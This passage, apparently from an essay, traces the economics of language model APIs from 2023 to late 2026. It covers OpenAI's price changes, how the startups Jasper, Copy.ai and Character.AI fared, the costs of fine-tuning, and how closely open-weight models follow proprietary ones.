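| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 0.7 cents |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | $0.05 | $0.40 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-5.4 nano | spring 2026 | $0.20 | $1.25 | 1.1 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | before 30 July 2026 | about $1.00 | about $6.00 | 5.2 cents |
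| GPT-5.6 Luna | after the cut of 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | 1.0 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.5 cents |

Prices did rise in 2026, though not in the way the commenters feared. OpenAI charged more for each new small model than for the one before. OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists GPT-5.4 nano at four times the input price of GPT-5 nano. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna as roughly equivalent to the earlier nano models, yet Luna at first cost about five times as much as GPT-5.4 nano. The new models were better, but a customer with a simple task may not have needed the improvement.

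Competition reversed the increase within months. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% while cheaper Chinese open-weight models were pressing it and Anthropic to justify their prices. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described customers from Silicon Valley to Europe turning to the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek. By September, Fortune (2026) was comparing tokens to salt and wheat, goods that buyers treat as interchangeable. The restaurant analogy implied that OpenAI's rivals would go bankrupt, but they had not, and some were undercutting it.

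GPT-6 Luna halved the price again on 22 September. OpenAI credited better caching and more efficient ways of running the model (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), an explanation similar to the one it gave in 2023. Doubts about its profits had also returned, and Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* questioned whether the summer's prices would make OpenAI any money. But a company can lose money overall while making a profit on each API request, because it also pays to train new models and serve free chatbot users.

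When Woolf wrote in March 2023, OpenAI's cheapest good model was also about the best it sold through the API. That changed six days later, when GPT-4 arrived at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, 15 and 30 times the price of gpt-3.5-turbo. The price gap has since widened. On OpenAI's autumn 2026 price list, the flagship GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna.

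OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that rate, prices would have fallen more than 3,000-fold between March 2023 and September 2026. GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth of gpt-3.5-turbo's launch price for input and a quarter of it for output. This doesn't contradict Altman, because GPT-6 Luna is far more capable, but it does mean that customers have received much of the progress as better models rather than lower prices.

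Prices per token have also become a poorer guide to the cost of a job. OpenAI now charges a tenth of the usual input price for text that it has recently processed and stored, which makes long chats and long instructions cheaper to repeat. But newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna can work through a problem before answering, and customers pay for these reasoning tokens as output. At GPT-6 Luna's rates, classifying a million blog titles with 80 tokens of instructions each would cost about $10. If the model wrote 200 reasoning tokens per title, the job would cost about $110, more than twice what it would have cost with Woolf's fine-tuned babbage in 2023.

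## What happened to startups, custom models and open models

Tokens became cheap just as the companies that resold them began to lose customers. Woolf's essay names the startups Jasper and Copy.ai, which built their products on GPT-3, and Character.AI, which trained its own models. By December 2026 Jasper had changed its business, another company had bought Copy.ai, and Character.AI was bankrupt.

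### Jasper and Copy.ai

Jasper and Copy.ai each put GPT-3 inside a tool for writing advertisements, blog posts and other marketing copy. According to Asplund's *AI writing goes enterprise*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Jasper's annual recurring revenue (the amount its current subscriptions would bring in over a year) had reached $72 million by November 2022, up 70%. Copy.ai's had reached $10 million, more than four times its earlier level. Many of the first customers were freelancers who spoke English as a second language and sold the text on sites such as Upwork.

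OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of that month, so anyone could get similar text for free. Jasper's chief executive, Dave Rogenmoser, soon had a video call with Sam Altman. According to Turing Post's *Jasper AI*, Rogenmoser told Altman that Jasper was paying OpenAI a great deal for GPT-3, and that the companies would have to rethink their strategies if ChatGPT stayed free. OpenAI did add a paid version, but it cost only $20 a month, while Jasper's customers typically paid between $50 and $80.

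On 10 July 2023, Jasper laid off staff. In *A difficult decision today to set Jasper up for the future*, Rogenmoser (2023) mentioned "an explosion of consumer AI tools" and told employees that the company would focus on marketing teams at mid-size and large businesses. In *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows*, McKay reports that Jasper also lowered its 2023 revenue forecast by at least 30%. In September, Jasper cut its internal valuation by 20%, from $1.5 billion to about $1.2 billion, and Timothy Young, a former president of Dropbox, replaced Rogenmoser as CEO.

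Jasper survived. In a press release on 3 December 2026, Jasper (2026) described itself as a company for "enterprise marketing" and announced that the research firm Forrester had named it a leader in content creation software. The release shows that Jasper still has a product and customers, but not whether it has regained the revenue it lost.

Copy.ai began to change course before ChatGPT existed. In *Chris Lu, co-founder of Copy.ai, on generative AI in the enterprise*, Lu told Asplund that the warning came in autumn 2022, when the note-taking app Notion began promoting a test version of its own AI writer. Lu concluded that every application would add such a feature and that Copy.ai could not defend its product against them. ChatGPT, which was free, then disrupted Copy.ai's business and, in his view, its competitors' businesses too.

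Copy.ai moved from writing single pieces of text, such as a sales email, to carrying out whole sequences of work. Its software would research a prospect, write a series of emails and file them in the customer's sales database. On 15 October 2025 Fullcast (2025), which makes software for planning and managing sales, announced that it had bought Copy.ai, without giving a price. It now sells the product as Fullcast Propel.

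The cheap ChatGPT API probably did not cause the original damage, because customers had started to leave for ChatGPT before the API went on sale, and it made the companies' main input cheaper. Asplund put their gross margin at 60%, so delivering the service cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue. If all 40 cents had gone on GPT-3 tokens, a tenfold price cut would have reduced the cost to 4 cents. The low price did help their competitors, since a newcomer could build a similar tool for very little and an established software company could afford to include one in an existing subscription. Asplund lists writing features in Notion, Grammarly, Microsoft Word and Google Docs, along with many copycats.

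Woolf was therefore right not to envy startups whose main business was generating text, although the chatbot hurt them more than the API that prompted his essay did. Features in office software then made it hard for the startups to win back their old customers.

A startup could rent its model and still grow. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, started on OpenAI's GPT-4 and later added models from Anthropic and Google. Its recurring revenue was $15 million when Asplund described the upheaval at Jasper and Copy.ai, and Sacra later put it at $195 million, almost three times Jasper's figure for November 2022. Harvey's software also generates text, but law firms pay for it to work on contracts and case files, and a general chatbot subscription did not replace it as easily as it replaced blog-post generators.

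### Character.AI

Woolf mentioned Character.AI as a joke at its expense. After turning ChatGPT into GLaDOS with a short prompt, he added, "apropos of nothing", that a company specialising in character chatbots had just raised about $250 million at a $1 billion valuation. Later that month, Character.AI announced that it had raised only $150 million, at the same valuation.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left for Google in August 2024. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company said that many more pre-trained models had become available since it started, and that it would use them more. It planned to put more effort into post-training, the further training that shapes how an existing model behaves. By 2025, it had stopped developing its own models and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or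 New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company "gave up" on its founders' aspirations, as Futurism reported.

This supports half of Woolf's point. A character chatbot didn't need a model that its owner had trained from scratch, but Character.AI replaced its own with free model weights that it could keep training, rather than with ChatGPT's API.

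The ease of copying the idea did not drive away Character.AI's users either. The platform had 20 million a month in February 2025, but they paid very little. PYMNTS reports annualised revenue of about $30 million in mid-2025, mostly from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, or about $1.50 per user per year. Monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, but *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that computing still took 45% of costs. Character.AI offered long conversations, which are especially expensive to run.

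Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributed the decision to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Koebler (2026) drew a wider lesson from the court papers in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The lawsuits make the company a poor test of AI economics in general, but its losses show that a company using free weights can still have a large computing bill.

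The bankruptcy auction ended with two winning bids. A company called Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the platform's intellectual property and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two bids total about 5% of the valuation Woolf had mentioned. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

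### Fine-tuning after GPT-3

On 4 January 2024, less than a year after Woolf argued that ChatGPT's API made most text-generating AI obsolete, OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models, including text-davinci-003 and babbage. Models that customers had fine-tuned from them also stopped working, including Woolf's blog-title classifier. Retraining one classifier that had cost $2 is a small nuisance, but a company with dozens of them had to retrain and test each one on a newer model. Woolf had listed downtime and price rises among the risks of renting a model, but not the chance that the provider would withdraw it.

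Demand for fine-tuning continued after GPT-3. On 22 August 2023, OpenAI started letting customers fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo, charging $0.008 per 1,000 tokens for training. Using a fine-tuned model cost $0.012 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.016 per 1,000 output tokens, eight times the ordinary rates at the time.

At those prices, a customer could save money only by removing a very long prompt. If a text has *n* tokens and its instructions *s* tokens, the ordinary model is more expensive on input when

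0.0015 × (*n* + *s*) > 0.012 × *n*

or *s* > 7*n*. For a 20-token blog title, the instructions would have to exceed 140 tokens. OpenAI reported that early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90%. Processing a tenth of the tokens at eight times the price saves 20%, and that was the best case. Most customers would have needed a different reason to fine-tune, such as better accuracy or a more consistent style.

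Copy.ai had such a reason in one case. Lu generally thought fine-tuning was a waste of time, because a better and cheaper general model might appear the next day. But he made an exception for a customer that needed to sort websites into its own categories, each with an exact identifier in its database. Fine-tuned models have usually beaten prompted ones at this sort of job.

Lu also described moving from rented to custom models, as Woolf had recommended. One of Copy.ai's workflows used an expensive general model to extract three areas of growth and three of difficulty from a company's earnings call. Each run produced an example that could later help train a specialised model, which Lu expected to cost a tenth as much to run. The general model would do the labelling that had made custom training laborious, but it would also pass on its mistakes unless somebody checked the examples.

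The change was more discouraging for hobbyists. Woolf wrote that it would be harder for him to keep maintaining aitextgen, his package for training small text generators, unless he found another niche for it. The small models available to its users in 2023 were weak, but much better free ones would soon appear.

### Open-weight models catch up

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta had released one, LLaMA, to researchers on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the essay, and within about a week somebody posted the files publicly. In Meta's tests, a version with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. But LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions and only continued the text it was given.

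Researchers at Stanford added that training five days after Woolf published. They had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then used them to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA, all for less than $600. When five of the researchers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred the new model, Alpaca, 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test was small and the judges had helped make Alpaca, so it doesn't prove that the two models were equally good. Companies couldn't build on Alpaca because Meta's licence for LLaMA ruled out commercial use.

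Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed commercial use but was much weaker than ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined the results of four benchmarks into one score, and gpt-3.5-turbo got 75.7 while the largest Llama 2 got 39.9.

The French company Mistral came much closer in December with Mixtral. In Mistral's own tests, Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in a conversation out of 10, Mixtral scored 8.30 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.32. Llama 2 had also matched GPT-3.5 on the exam, with 69.9%, but scored only 6.86 in conversation. Matching GPT-3.5 on the exam was therefore weak evidence that a model could replace ChatGPT, and Mixtral's conversation score was stronger evidence.

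SemiAnalysis dates the end of the GPT-3.5 gap later, to the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That seems too late. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between the release of each open model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as well. For Llama 3.1 the gap was 71 days, so it outscored every proprietary model available before mid-May 2024, including GPT-4. Even by SemiAnalysis's date, an open model matched gpt-3.5-turbo within 17 months of its launch.

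The table gives Raschka's figures for several large releases, with most of the dates from a timeline in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind the best proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
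| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day for every day without a stronger open release. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index Raschka used, while the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka noted that the labs may have reached these levels earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the questions by accident, so private tests are probably better for predicting how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

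A lag of a few months matters little to someone whose task GPT-3.5 could already do. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says that the best closed models keep making valuable new tasks possible, while open models make a task dramatically cheaper once they can do it. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists Llama 4 Scout, a much more capable model than GPT-3.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens. That is $0.0001 per 1,000, a twentieth of the price that astonished Woolf.

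It is also what OpenAI charges for input to GPT-6 Luna, so a customer with a simple job no longer saves much by choosing an open model over OpenAI's cheapest. The savings are larger for demanding work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much.

Some good models can run without a hosting company. In August 2025 OpenAI itself released gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, as many laptops have. OpenAI reported that the model performed similarly to o3-mini, released that January, and scored 85.3% on the exam where GPT-3.5 had scored 70.0%. A hobbyist with such a laptop could now run a better text generator than the one that had made Woolf doubt the point of maintaining aitextgen.

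### Renting without depending on one provider

Open weights remove several of the risks that Woolf gave as reasons to leave ChatGPT's API. Many companies host the same popular models, so a customer can switch hosts if one fails or raises its price. Customers can also run the model themselves and decide what to filter. They may still have to train away some refusals, because developers usually train open models to decline certain requests.

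A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou provided early evidence of why this matters when they gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models the same tasks. The share of programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5 and from 52% to 10% for GPT-4. The newer versions often put formatting marks around the code, which a person would ignore but which could crash software expecting code alone, so the drop didn't mean that the models had lost the ability to program. OpenAI let developers request the March versions for a while, then withdrew them.

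The remaining exception, out-of-date knowledge, applies to open models too, because their training data also ends on some date. An owner can train the model on newer text. They can also put recent documents in the prompt, but so can customers of closed models.

Switching between closed providers has turned out to be fairly easy. Lu recalled that Copy.ai adopted GPT-4 in spring 2023, found it slow and expensive, moved to Anthropic's first Claude model about a month later, and returned to OpenAI when GPT-4 Turbo came out. The company then built its platform to work with any model, which protected it from any one supplier's prices and failures without requiring it to run models itself.

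Running a model in-house is still demanding, as it was in 2022. Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at 8 bits each. That would fill 13 processors with 80 GB of memory each. These processors usually come in servers of eight, so a company would need 16, which would cost about $23,000 a month at $2 an hour each.

A smaller model may fit on one processor, which at the same rate costs $1,440 a month even when idle. That would buy 14.4 billion input tokens, or almost 11 billion words, at Llama 4 Scout's hosted price. Few companies have that much text to process, and those that do must also pay somebody to keep the system working. Confidential data or a need for full control may justify the expense, but a hosted model is usually cheaper.

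The supply of new open models also depends on the companies that pay to train them and the governments that allow their release. Mozilla noted that the US government had debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 before deciding against it. A ban could have cut off future releases, but copies already downloaded around the world would have been hard to recall.

In a May 2025 blog post, Woolf argued that the companies selling language models might never earn enough to repay their investors, but that the models were useful anyway. If OpenAI and every other provider collapsed and nobody ever trained a better model, he wrote, people could still use open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. Specialised hosting companies could run them at a profit because they wouldn't have to recover the cost of training.
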